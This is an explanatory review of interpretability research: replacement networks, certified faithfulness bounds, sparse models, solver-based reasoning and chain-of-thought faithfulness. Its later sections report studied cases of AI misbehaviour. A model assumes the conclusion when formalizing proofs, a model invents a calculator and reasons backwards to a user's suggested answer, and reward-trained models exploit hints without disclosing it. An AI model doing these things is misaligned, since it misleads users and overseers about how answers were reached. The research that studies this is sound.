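Hadad and colleagues can prove that a few filters are enough to reproduce a network's behavior, but people still have to find out what each filter responds to. This is especially hard in language models, where many neurons respond to things with nothing obvious in common. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a replacement network, to stand in for one layer of the model. Only a few of its nodes are active at any time, and people can usually name what each one responds to. From these names, researchers conclude, for instance, that the model is "thinking about" laboratory work. Because the names describe the replacement's nodes, such conclusions can be no more reliable than the match between the replacement and the model.

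### Autoencoders and transcoders

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In the smallest GPT-2, the list has 768 numbers. Each block of the model updates these numbers twice by adding to them. First an attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feedforward network, processes each token separately.

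A sparse autoencoder takes the list h and rebuilds it by way of a much wider layer of nodes, called features:

f = ReLU(W₁·h + b₁)

SAE(h) = W₂·f + b₂ ≈ h.

A transcoder uses the same formulas, but its output has to match what the MLP would produce from h:

TC(h) = W₂·f + b₂ ≈ MLP(h).

An autoencoder describes a model's activations at one point in the network, while a transcoder describes what one of its layers does. Training minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the feature values, and this second term keeps most features at zero. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes λ as the setting that trades sparsity against faithfulness, so some error is part of the design.

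Suppose a layer with two numbers per token must represent three concepts, cars, animals and food. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Researchers call this superposition. Take an autoencoder that has one feature for each direction and no constants, and that uses the same directions to compute the features and to rebuild the input. For a token about a car, at (1, 0), the features are 1, 0 and 0, and the autoencoder rebuilds (1, 0) exactly. A token about a car and an animal is at the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87). Its features are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the correct features are active, but the output is (0.25, 0.43), only half of the original.

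People who trace circuits through replacement layers usually correct this shortfall by adding an error term for one fixed prompt, equal to whatever the replacement missed, here another (0.25, 0.43). The patched model then reproduces the original exactly, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. But the error term has no label saying what it represents, and its value is right only for that prompt. The patched model also keeps the attention patterns fixed, so the explanation doesn't cover how the model chooses which words to attend to.

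Feature names come from another language model, which summarises passages that activate the feature. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, gives one GPT-2 feature two machine-written labels that agree, "specific mentions of car makes and models" and "specific makes and models of vehicles". For another feature in the same layer, it lists one label about proper nouns related to "Car" and another about repeated mentions of an entity such as "Carpi". The first of these labels could easily mislead someone searching for car features.

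### Changing one word

If a feature marks a concept, it should presumably stay active when someone rewords the sentence. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five families of open models. They chose a target word in each of 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, preferring words with many senses, and reworded the text before it. The mildest change swapped one word for a dictionary synonym, the next swapped every content word, and the harshest had a language model rephrase the sentence. They then compared the 20 strongest features at the target word before and after:

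overlap = (features on both lists) / (features on either list).

Fifteen shared features give 15/25 = 0.6, and ten give 10/30 = 0.33. The table shows averages over all layers.

| Model | Replacement | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
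| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Their headline figures, a drop of 73 per cent for one synonym and 95 per cent for a rephrasing, describe the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder, the least stable of the nine. The others do better, though none does well. Transcoders are far more stable than autoencoders on GPT-2 but less stable on Gemma 2. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports the same split in published comparisons of how well the two kinds fit their models, with transcoders ahead on GPT-2 and behind on Gemma 2.

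These overlaps are also lower than real rewording would give. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff ran all the paraphrases, recorded the range of each number in the residual stream, and searched the box spanning those ranges for the point with the smallest overlap. If the original sentence sits at (0, 0) and two paraphrases sit at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box includes (1, 1), which neither paraphrase produces. With 768 numbers, far more of the box is unlike anything the paraphrases produce. A corner of a 768-dimensional cube is about 28 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face is.

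Ladner and Althoff's main illustration, which has the same weakness, is a request to explain how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online. In Gemma 2, four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" concern biology, including mould growth and cellular processes. One permitted rewording changes "someone" to "somebody". Ladner and Althoff searched the box for a point where the biology features were weak, and found one where features such as professional accountability had replaced all four in the top eight. They argue that a safety auditor who reads features would block the first request and let the second through. That could happen, but they don't show that "somebody" or any other actual wording produces the point they found.

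### Bounding the misfit

Stable features wouldn't prove much anyway. A replacement that shows the same harmless features for every input has a perfect overlap of 1 and describes nothing. Ladner and Althoff therefore define faithfulness separately. A replacement is δ-equivalent to the model on a region if, for every h in the region,

|h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ for an autoencoder, or |MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ for a transcoder,

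where the bars stand for the largest error in any single number of the list. In the example with three concepts, a region that contains both tokens needs a δ of at least 0.43, because that is the larger error at (0.5, 0.87). One badly rebuilt number out of 768 is enough to make δ large.

To find δ, they join the MLP and the transcoder into one difference network, much as Hadad and colleagues joined a network to its circuit. A verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by at most δ over the whole box. The search starts at δ = 100, halves δ after each proof and doubles it after each failure, then narrows the range between a proved value and a failed one. A separate attack searches for the largest error. The true worst case lies between the largest error the attack finds and the smallest δ the verifier proves.

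The replacement layer is hard to verify because it is wide, with 24,576 features for GPT-2. But its only nonlinear step is a single layer of ReLUs, with weighted sums before and after it. The verifier can therefore compute the range of each feature, replace each ReLU with a straight line plus a margin of error, and combine everything into one 768-by-768 matrix. This avoids representing the input box in 24,576 dimensions, which saves a factor of 32 in time and memory. The verifier can also subtract this matrix from the corresponding one for the MLP before applying the input box, so their shared part cancels. A typical check of one sentence in one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. Ladner and Althoff used the proof checker Lean to prove the steps they added, but the result still depends on the underlying verifier, CORA, being sound.

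Ladner and Althoff found a substantial gap in every layer of GPT-2. In layer 1, the autoencoder was typically within 1 of the true values, an error about as large as the change in the model's own values when the wording changes. Later layers were so much worse that the researchers doubt the features mean anything there. Both the errors found by the attack and the verifier's error limits grew with depth, so a loose verifier doesn't explain the increase. Transcoders had larger gaps than autoencoders, as expected, since they have to imitate a computation rather than reproduce their input.

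The other models' autoencoders also fit worse in deeper layers, and the limits on their error are less precise. In layer 1 of Llama 3.2, the worst error after one word is replaced with a synonym is typically between 0.06 and 0.23. After a full rephrasing, it is between 0.19 and 1.9, because for nearly all of the 131,072 features, the verifier can no longer determine whether they are on.

### Training for a smaller gap

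An autoencoder normally trains only on unmodified text. Verification-aware training adds a penalty for the size of the error region that the verifier computes around each sentence. When Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 this way, the certified limit fell by about 90 per cent and the number of active features per token fell from 74 to 14.

Those figures need some context. After retraining, the typical limit was still around 50 for the boxes built from paraphrases, compared with less than 1 in layer 1. And the gain depends on the size of the box. Ladner and Althoff also tried boxes in which every number may move by the same fixed amount:

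| Largest change to each number | Typical limit, original | Typical limit, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

For the smallest box, which is almost the sentence itself, retraining nearly tripled the limit. The retrained autoencoder probably fits ordinary text worse, as Ladner and Althoff acknowledge, but holds up better as the input moves away. The limits in the last row are too large to be useful, but they matter because most boxes built from paraphrases are about as large as the box in that row, or larger.

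Retraining also did little to guarantee which features stay in the top 20. The verifier counts a top-20 feature as kept if fewer than 20 others could exceed its lowest possible value. Suppose only the top two matter, and features A, B and C range over 5 to 7, 3 to 6 and 1 to 4. Only B can exceed A's lowest value, so A certainly stays. Both A and C can exceed B's lowest value, so B might drop out. By this count, only two or three of the top 20 features provably survive in the retrained autoencoder. More may survive, because the count assumes that all features can take their worst-case values at the same time.

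Part of the problem lies in GPT-2 itself, which changes its prediction of the next word for 21 per cent of the one-synonym paraphrases. A faithful replacement of an unstable model has to be unstable too, and Ladner and Althoff think this explains why the features survive so poorly. That is a reasonable guess, but they can't separate the model's instability from the replacement's, because a model's inner values can shift a lot without changing the next word, and a tiny shift can flip a near-tie between two words.

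### What a close fit leaves open

The certified limits apply to one layer at a time. Each layer's box comes from values the model produced on the paraphrases, and nobody has proved that the earlier layers keep every permitted input inside it. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block separately and proving that its outputs always fall within the next block's box. In layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are still about five times too small for this. The crosscoder recipe for whole-model proofs had a similar problem because its errors grew at every layer.

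A replacement layer can also fit closely but have too few features to represent a dangerous concept, and an auditor who reads the feature list would see nothing wrong. Ladner and Althoff point out that a gap that stays large after training can mean there are too few features, but this helps only if omitting the concept noticeably widens the gap.

δ concerns only numbers, so it can't show whether a feature's label is right. A replacement could match the layer exactly and still have a feature called "cars" that responds to the letters c, a and r. The usual check is to have a language model predict a feature's activity from its label and score the predictions. Ladner and Althoff cite another team's finding that autoencoders get similar scores whether they are trained on real models or on models with random weights. One possible reason is that the text itself has structure, and even random layers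 pass much of it on. A high score therefore can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Matching an algorithm to a model has the same limitation, since Sutter and colleagues matched one to untrained models.

There is evidence that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an outsider's account of this in 2024 and 2025. Teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" turned out to respond to vaguely religious text and sometimes to text with no apparent connection. This is a problem for the claim that the model *contains* the listed concepts, since another training run would have produced a different list.

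### Training models with few connections

Another approach is to make the model itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

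They then looked for the circuits that perform 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an automatic search removed as many parts of the model as possible while keeping performance on the task high, holding each removed part at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predict text equally well. Removing only the circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task.

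The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One early neuron is active after either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. Gao and colleagues spent about a day's work on each of three such circuits, and checked their descriptions by changing values inside the model.

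The circuit for closing brackets gave Gao and colleagues a better test, because it predicts mistakes. The model marks each opening square bracket and averages the marks over all the preceding text. A high average means a list inside a list, which needs two closing brackets. If the cut-off is 0.15, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. Two among 20 tokens give only 0.1, so the circuit predicts that the model will wrongly close just one. Gao and colleagues found that long nested lists do cause mistakes in the full model, as does an unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Few explanations of language models have produced such specific predictions about untested inputs.

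Gao and colleagues still rely on tests as evidence for their circuits. They say that holding parts at their average values isn't a perfect measure of faithfulness, and that full confidence would need some form of causal scrubbing. In the harder circuits, concepts remain spread over several parts that also have other functions.

The main objection to sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the leading models. To explain an existing model, the researchers train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. But a sparse model with bridges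 is another replacement network, so its fit to the original model also has to be checked.

Later work has examined individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the surviving weights have explanations of their own, but that this was not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary model.

### Reading the neurons directly

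Researchers built replacement layers because they thought ordinary neurons were unreadable, but in 2026 several of them began to doubt this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features, and they built a method for tracing circuits through the neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise".

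In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as two "poles". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots, and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. The blogger thezvi quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything*.

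Cammarata's best example is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts, but he now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann or a snail. The explanation is good because it rules things out. Another neuron began by responding to "iy", grew to cover "diy" and ended up responding to "do it yourself". Its explanation is harder to assess because a few such steps can join almost any two meanings, which makes it easy to vary in the sense that worried Ayonrinde and Jaburi.

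The progress since 2023 is also smaller than it looks, because the figures being compared measure different things. In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI explained 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the earlier figure counted neurons for which a short explanation by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variation in activity, which was 5,203 out of 307,000. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test. thezvi likewise objects that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent was not like for like.

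Anthropic (November 2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, separately found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If these findings hold, they remove the gap that Ladner and Althoff measured, because the neurons are part of the model itself, not a stand-in for it. The labels would still need checking, since "pointed outline" is as hard to specify formally as "pedestrian", and Cammarata's figures rest on judgements made with AI tools. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he calls the audit preliminary and the technical paper is still to come.

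Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. He also doubts that labeling neurons separately gives a complete account of a model, since a neuron that looks harmless could contribute to something dangerous when it is active together with another. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons.

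## A language model that hands its reasoning to a solver

Neurons and features are hard to interpret because nobody designed them to be read. A language model can also write out its reasoning as a program, which people can read and a solver can run to compute the answer. Proponents call such an explanation faithful by construction, because the answer comes from running the program. That is true of the step from program to answer, but the solver doesn't check the earlier step, called formalisation, in which the model translates the question into a formal language the solver can read.

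### Translate, then solve

In ordinary chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, the model also writes the answer and can ignore its own steps. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give an example about a man who sells some of his 13 Lego sets for $15 each, buys eight video games for $20 each and has $5 left. The model calculated that 13 sets would bring in $195 and that the games cost $160, added 195 and 5 to get 200, and answered that he had 0 sets left. Nothing in the reasoning leads to 0. (He needed $165, so he sold 11 sets and kept two.)

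Their system has the model write code, with a comment in English above each step. In one question, Rob takes 2 hours to shingle a house, and Royce takes 40 minutes more than twice as long. The code is:

minutes_rob = 2 * 60

minutes_royce = minutes_rob * 2 + 40

The Python interpreter runs the program and outputs 280. With ordinary chain of thought, the model mixed up hours and minutes and answered 120. For other tasks, the model writes facts and rules for a logic engine, a goal for a planning program, or family relations that can be combined using a small set of rules, such as "the son of a daughter is a grandson".

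With OpenAI's Codex as the translator, this method beat ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten datasets. Accuracy rose from 63 to 72 per cent on school mathematics and from 49 to 59 per cent on family relations. On multi-step general-knowledge questions it fell from 73 to 63 per cent, partly because Codex often made grammatical errors in the logic language. When the model had to work out the answer itself after writing the program, instead of passing the program to the solver, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 51 percentage points.

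The guarantee doesn't cover the English comments, because the interpreter skips them. A comment could describe one calculation while the code below it does another. The guarantee also doesn't cover facts from the model's memory. When asked whether an apple would sink in water, the model wrote a density of 0.75 for the apple and 1 for water, and the solver correctly derived "no". If the model had written 1.2 for the apple, the solver would have derived "yes" just as rigorously.

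Lyu and colleagues also asked people to check the reasoning behind right answers. The raters found only two-thirds of the reasoning on general-knowledge questions fully correct. One program reached the right answer, that Karachi was among Alexander the Great's conquests, by relying on the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Lyu and colleagues accept that the translation stage remains opaque, so the program doesn't explain why the model wrote it and not another.

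### One problem from sentence to answer

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, applied the same idea to logic puzzles, with a different solver for each type. In one puzzle, the question is whether the series "Black Mirror" is popular. GPT-4 translated the relevant sentences like this, with each rule holding for every x:

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| If a Netflix show is popular, Karen will binge-watch it. | NetflixShow(x) ∧ Popular(x) → BingeWatch(Karen, x) |
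| If and only if Karen binge-watches a Netflix show, she will download it. | NetflixShow(x) ∧ BingeWatch(Karen, x) ↔ Download(Karen, x) |
| "Black Mirror" is a Netflix show that Karen does not download. | NetflixShow(BlackMirror) ∧ ¬Download(Karen, BlackMirror) |

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", and ↔ means that each side implies the other. The solver, Prover9, can show that the series is not popular by assuming it is and finding a contradiction. If "Black Mirror" is popular, Karen binge-watches it by the first formula and downloads it by the second. The third formula rules that out, so the assumption is false, and the system correctly answers "false".

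The second formula is slightly wrong, however. Under it, Karen downloads something exactly when it is a Netflix show she binge-watches, so she can never download anything else, such as a weather app. The sentence doesn't imply this. The answer is right only because the puzzle's question doesn't involve her other downloads.

The table compares Logic-LM with ordinary chain of thought, both using GPT-4. The accuracy figures are for Logic-LM without its repair step.

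| Problems | Accuracy, chain of thought | Accuracy, Logic-LM | Formulas that ran | Formulas that ran after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (synthetic deduction) | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% | 100% |
| ProofWriter (synthetic deduction) | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| FOLIO (logic puzzles written by experts) | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 85.8% |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering objects) | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% | 100% |
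| AR-LSAT (law school entrance puzzles) | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% | 39.8% |

When the formulas don't run, Logic-LM falls back on ordinary chain of thought, so about two-thirds of its answers to the law school puzzles did not come from a solver. On PrOntoQA, every set of formulas ran, but a sixth of the answers were still wrong. Provers make very few mistakes on problems this small, so nearly all of those errors must come from translating the problems into formulas.

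In the repair step, the system sends the model the faulty formula, the solver's error message and a few example corrections, and the model tries again. This works for bad grammar but can miss errors of meaning. In one puzzle, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote that Dan ranks over Eve. The formula was grammatical, so the solver gave no error message. On FOLIO, repair made more formulas run, but accuracy among those that ran fell from 80.4 to 79.9 per cent. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) notes that parsers and provers can't detect errors of meaning, so researchers use the final answer's accuracy as a stand-in.

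### An "unless" that goes wrong

Suppose a company's policy is "We pay a claim unless it is late", and Dana's claim is late. Let L stand for "the claim is late" and P for "the company pays it". If the language model translates "unless" as "if", it writes L → P. The solver combines this with L and derives P, and the system tells Dana that the company will pay her. The derivation is valid, and the explanation matches exactly how the system computed the answer, but the answer is wrong because the company meant that it does not pay late claims.

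A correct translation isn't obvious either. Logic textbooks usually translate "P unless L" as ¬L → P, which leaves open whether the company pays late claims. Most people reading an insurance policy would assume that it refuses them. *Not What You Meant* (2026) prompts the model to write "P unless Q" as a rule that gives P when the other conditions hold and Q does not. The rule is for a logic program, which normally treats whatever it can't derive as false, so the program also refuses late claims.

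| Translation | Late claim | Claim on time |
|---|---|---|
| L → P ("unless" read as "if") | paid | undecided |
| ¬L → P (textbook) | undecided | paid |
| ¬L ↔ P (everyday reading) | not paid | paid |

Testing the system only on claims that arrive on time will never reveal the difference between the last two rows. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) calls a translation verdict-preserving but unfaithful if it gives the same solver verdict as a reference formula without being equivalent to it. To test whether formulas A and B are equivalent, a solver looks for a case where A holds and B fails, then for one where B holds and A fails. If neither exists, the formulas are equivalent. For the last two rows, the solver finds a late claim that the company pays, which the textbook formula allows and the everyday one forbids.

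### How often translation fails

In *LogicSkills* (2026), language models correctly translated English sentences into logic about 71 per cent of the time on average. About half of the 1,803 wrong formulas were grammatical but had the wrong meaning.

Translating mathematical statements has the same problem. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined seven systems that translate them into the language of the proof checker Lean. A review of 145 rejected translations classed 132 as real errors. Many were blatant, such as statements that are true whatever the numbers are, or statements with contradictory assumptions. Both kinds are easy to prove, which makes them dangerous in a system that rewards finished proofs.

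Results also depend heavily on the subject. *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims* (Farrugia and Dingli, 2026) tested LogicLLaMA, a small model trained for this kind of translation. It scored 0.85 out of 1 for logical equivalence on FOLIO, 0.80 on medical claims, and 0.48 on claims about drug interactions.

Some of the reported failures come from mistakes in the benchmarks' reference answers. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) cites a finding that about 11 per cent of FOLIO's original validation set contains errors, and found more faulty reference formulas by checking cases that two models consistently got "wrong". These mistakes don't account for the statements that are true whatever the numbers are.

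### Checking a translation without the right answer

The two-step equivalence test requires a correct formula, and a user who had one wouldn't need the translation. Singh and colleagues therefore use the test only to label thousands of translations as training data. They then train a language model on these to judge, from the problem and the translated formula alone, whether the translation is right.

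They tested it on 950 real translations, of which 260 preserved the verdict but were unfaithful. That share depends on how they built the benchmark, so it doesn't predict the error rate in use. The judge scored a good translation above a bad one 96 per cent of the time. A rival method, which translates the formula back into English and compares the result with the original, did so 58 per cent of the time on a smaller set, where guessing would give 50. The trained judge is clearly the better detector, but it is another neural network whose decisions nobody can check step by step. It therefore lowers the risk but doesn't restore the guarantee.

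*FOL-Proof* (2026) derives the possible readings of a sentence from its grammar and certifies a formula only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. For example, "Every guard checked a door" can mean that all the guards checked the same door or that each checked a different one. If the search finds no match or can't finish, the formula gets no certificate. The method assumes that people would accept every reading the grammar produces. The certificate also can't show which reading the writer intended, so if the grammar allowed both the textbook and the everyday "unless", it wouldn't settle Dana's case.

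### Programs that only print the answer

A program can also run correctly without showing how the model reached its answer. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 programs that three reasoning models wrote for scheduling, planning and logic puzzles. Although the models were prompted to leave the solving to the program, in 85 per cent of cases the model tried out solutions in its chain of thought, and usually reached a complete answer before writing the program.

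In one of their examples, Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. A proper program states these conditions and searches for a seating. A program that just prints "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3" also gives a correct answer, but the reasons for it are in the chain of thought, which may not reflect how the model got there. Some programs fall in between, such as one that fixes Ann's chair in advance and searches for the rest.

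Most programs searched properly. Of the 1,791 that ran, 9 per cent copied some or all of the answer from the chain of thought, and only 47 simply printed it. Copying does harm when the chain of thought is wrong. In those cases, 32 per cent of the programs that searched for themselves still found the right answer, while the 19 that printed the wrong answer could not.

When the models were asked not to solve the problem first, the behaviour fell by only about a quarter. Replacing every name, time and duration in the problem with a placeholder, and supplying the real values only when the program ran, reduced solving in the chain of thought by 97 per cent without lowering accuracy. Amonkar and colleagues tested this method only on two scheduling tasks, where the values are easy to separate from the structure of the problem.

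A model can also write the answer into its assumptions. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, which the models had to translate into Lean and prove. When each model wrote the translation and the proof together, Kim and colleagues found no sign of systematic cheating, and the models usually reported failure when they could not find a proof. When the models had to fix the translation first and write the proof in a separate step, GPT-5 added assumptions of its own in 107 cases, and in more than half of them it assumed the conclusion it was supposed to prove.

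Comparing the two steps exposes such additions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation in the second step, but it had already made its errors in the first. Asked about "a design by Max", it wrote a formula about a design that Max adores, and a language model acting as judge did not detect the error.

### Checking statements against a written policy

Companies would like to use this design to catch false statements by chatbots. Someone translates the company's policy into formulas once, and a language model then translates each statement the chatbot makes. A solver checks whether the statement follows from the policy, contradicts it, or does neither.

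Amazon offers a product of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks. According to *VERAFI* (2025), it implements a method that Bayless, Buliani and colleagues developed largely at Amazon and describe in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025). The method stores each policy rule as a formula alongside a version in ordinary language, so a person can compare the two.

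*AWS's Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*, Nihill's interview with Byron Cook, who leads the group, presents the company's case for the approach. Cook expects a travel or banking chatbot to supply an independently checkable record of why a decision was right. He concedes that the approach is less useful in ambiguous situations. The article's example is that sharks are fish and no fish live on land, so sharks don't live on land. The reasoning is valid, but the second premise isn't quite true, because mudskippers spend much of their lives out of the water, and a solver can't detect that error.

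Independent evidence exists for similar tasks, though not for Amazon's product. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) tested language models on 587 policies that determine who may open which files. The models explained each policy in words, then rebuilt it from their own explanation. The rebuilt policy often differed from the original in which requests it allowed. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon, stress that a solver certifies only what follows from the formulas it receives.

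Farrugia and Dingli built a similar checker for medical claims, which compares each claim with 98 digitally signed facts from nine sources. It marked 30 of 50 claims as verified, one as false and 19 as undecided. They describe the many undecided claims as an intended safety feature, which is fair, since a checker should not guess. But with so few facts, "undecided" may often mean only that the relevant fact is missing. The 30 verified results also depend on translation, the stage where LogicLLaMA did badly on drug interactions.

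### Back into prose

Some systems translate in the other direction, from a proof into words. When a verifier finishes, it can produce a certificate, a record of its evidence that another program can check. An auditor can't read it. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, trained one small network to explain certificates in English and a second to rebuild the certificate from the explanation. An ordinary program then compares the two certificates:

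soundness = (facts in both certificates) / (facts in the rebuilt certificate).

Suppose a certificate shows that a payment can go from "submitted" to "reviewed" to "paid". If an explanation mentions "submitted" and "approved", the certificate rebuilt from it has one correct fact out of two, so the explanation's soundness is 0.5. An explanation that mentions only "submitted" scores a perfect 1, although it leaves out most of the path. Rodriguez and colleagues measure such omissions separately.

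On 420 test certificates about financial compliance, 90.0 per cent of the system's explanations passed the soundness check, compared with 76.1 per cent for the best of 16 combinations of leading language models. The advantage comes largely from choosing among several ways of generating each explanation, since the best single way passed only 61.7 per cent of the time. For some certificates, the system chooses using the same check that is later used to evaluate it, so it has several chances to pass.

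An explanation may also pass the check without being true. The two networks trained together, so the second may learn to recover the right facts from wording that would mislead a person. The check compares only lists of states and paths, not the English. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the second network wrongly fails 3.6 per cent of good explanations, so they treat 90.0 per cent as a lower bound. That bound holds only if the network rarely passes bad explanations.

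### Where the design works best

This approach has succeeded most clearly in mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof written in Lean. If the kernel accepts every step, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, so nobody has to trust the person or machine that wrote the proof. Marra and colleagues name AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for writing such proofs, as a prominent example of combining a neural network with a symbolic checker. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, so the proofs did not depend on a model's translation.

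Translation is a much smaller worry here than with an insurance policy. Mathematicians must confirm that the theorem's statement in Lean matches the original problem, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, and much of it uses definitions that many people have already used and examined. But in logic puzzles, as Kim and colleagues point out, the model must invent every predicate and assumption itself, and no shared library limits what it can write.

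Lean's check establishes that the theorem is true, but not how the model found the proof, which ideas it tried first, or whether the reasoning it wrote along the way had anything to do with the result. The kernel would accept the same proof from any source.

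## A language model's written reasoning checked step by step

A language model's chain of thought may not record the actual steps that led to its answer, even when the problem is a two-digit sum. People who want to know how a model reached an answer usually read its chain of thought on the assumption that it does.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. Asked how, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the calculation with a replacement network and found a different method. One path added a number near 36 to a number near 60 and got roughly 92. A parallel path used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together,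 the two paths give 95.

The arithmetic in the model's account is correct. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add by a separate process, so its explanations need not match how it adds.

That account came after the answer, so it wasn't strictly a chain of thought. But Lindsey and colleagues also traced three cases in which the reasoning came first. To find the square root of 0.64, the model did compute the square root of 64, and it still got 8 when the researchers changed the user's suggested answer. For the cosine of 23423, which it can't work out directly, it claimed to use a calculator that it doesn't have, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation in the trace. In the third case, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model still had to multiply the cosine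 by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and reported a cosine of 0.8, when the true value is about 0.76. When the researchers suggested other answers, the reasoning changed to reach those.

These are hand-picked successes. The method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Like other methods that trace through replacement layers, it can't show why the model attended to the user's suggestion.

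### Planting a hint

Tracing is slow, so most tests of chains of thought look only at behaviour. Researchers add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, see whether it does, and then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers, or an answer attributed to an expert. The models followed the cues without mentioning them, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint, and computed

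faithfulness rate = (answers the hint changed, where the reasoning admits the hint) / (all answers the hint changed).

The disclosure rate is the share of hint-changed answers for which the written reasoning mentions using the hint. If a hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions using it in 12 of those 30, the rate is 40 per cent. The rate was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

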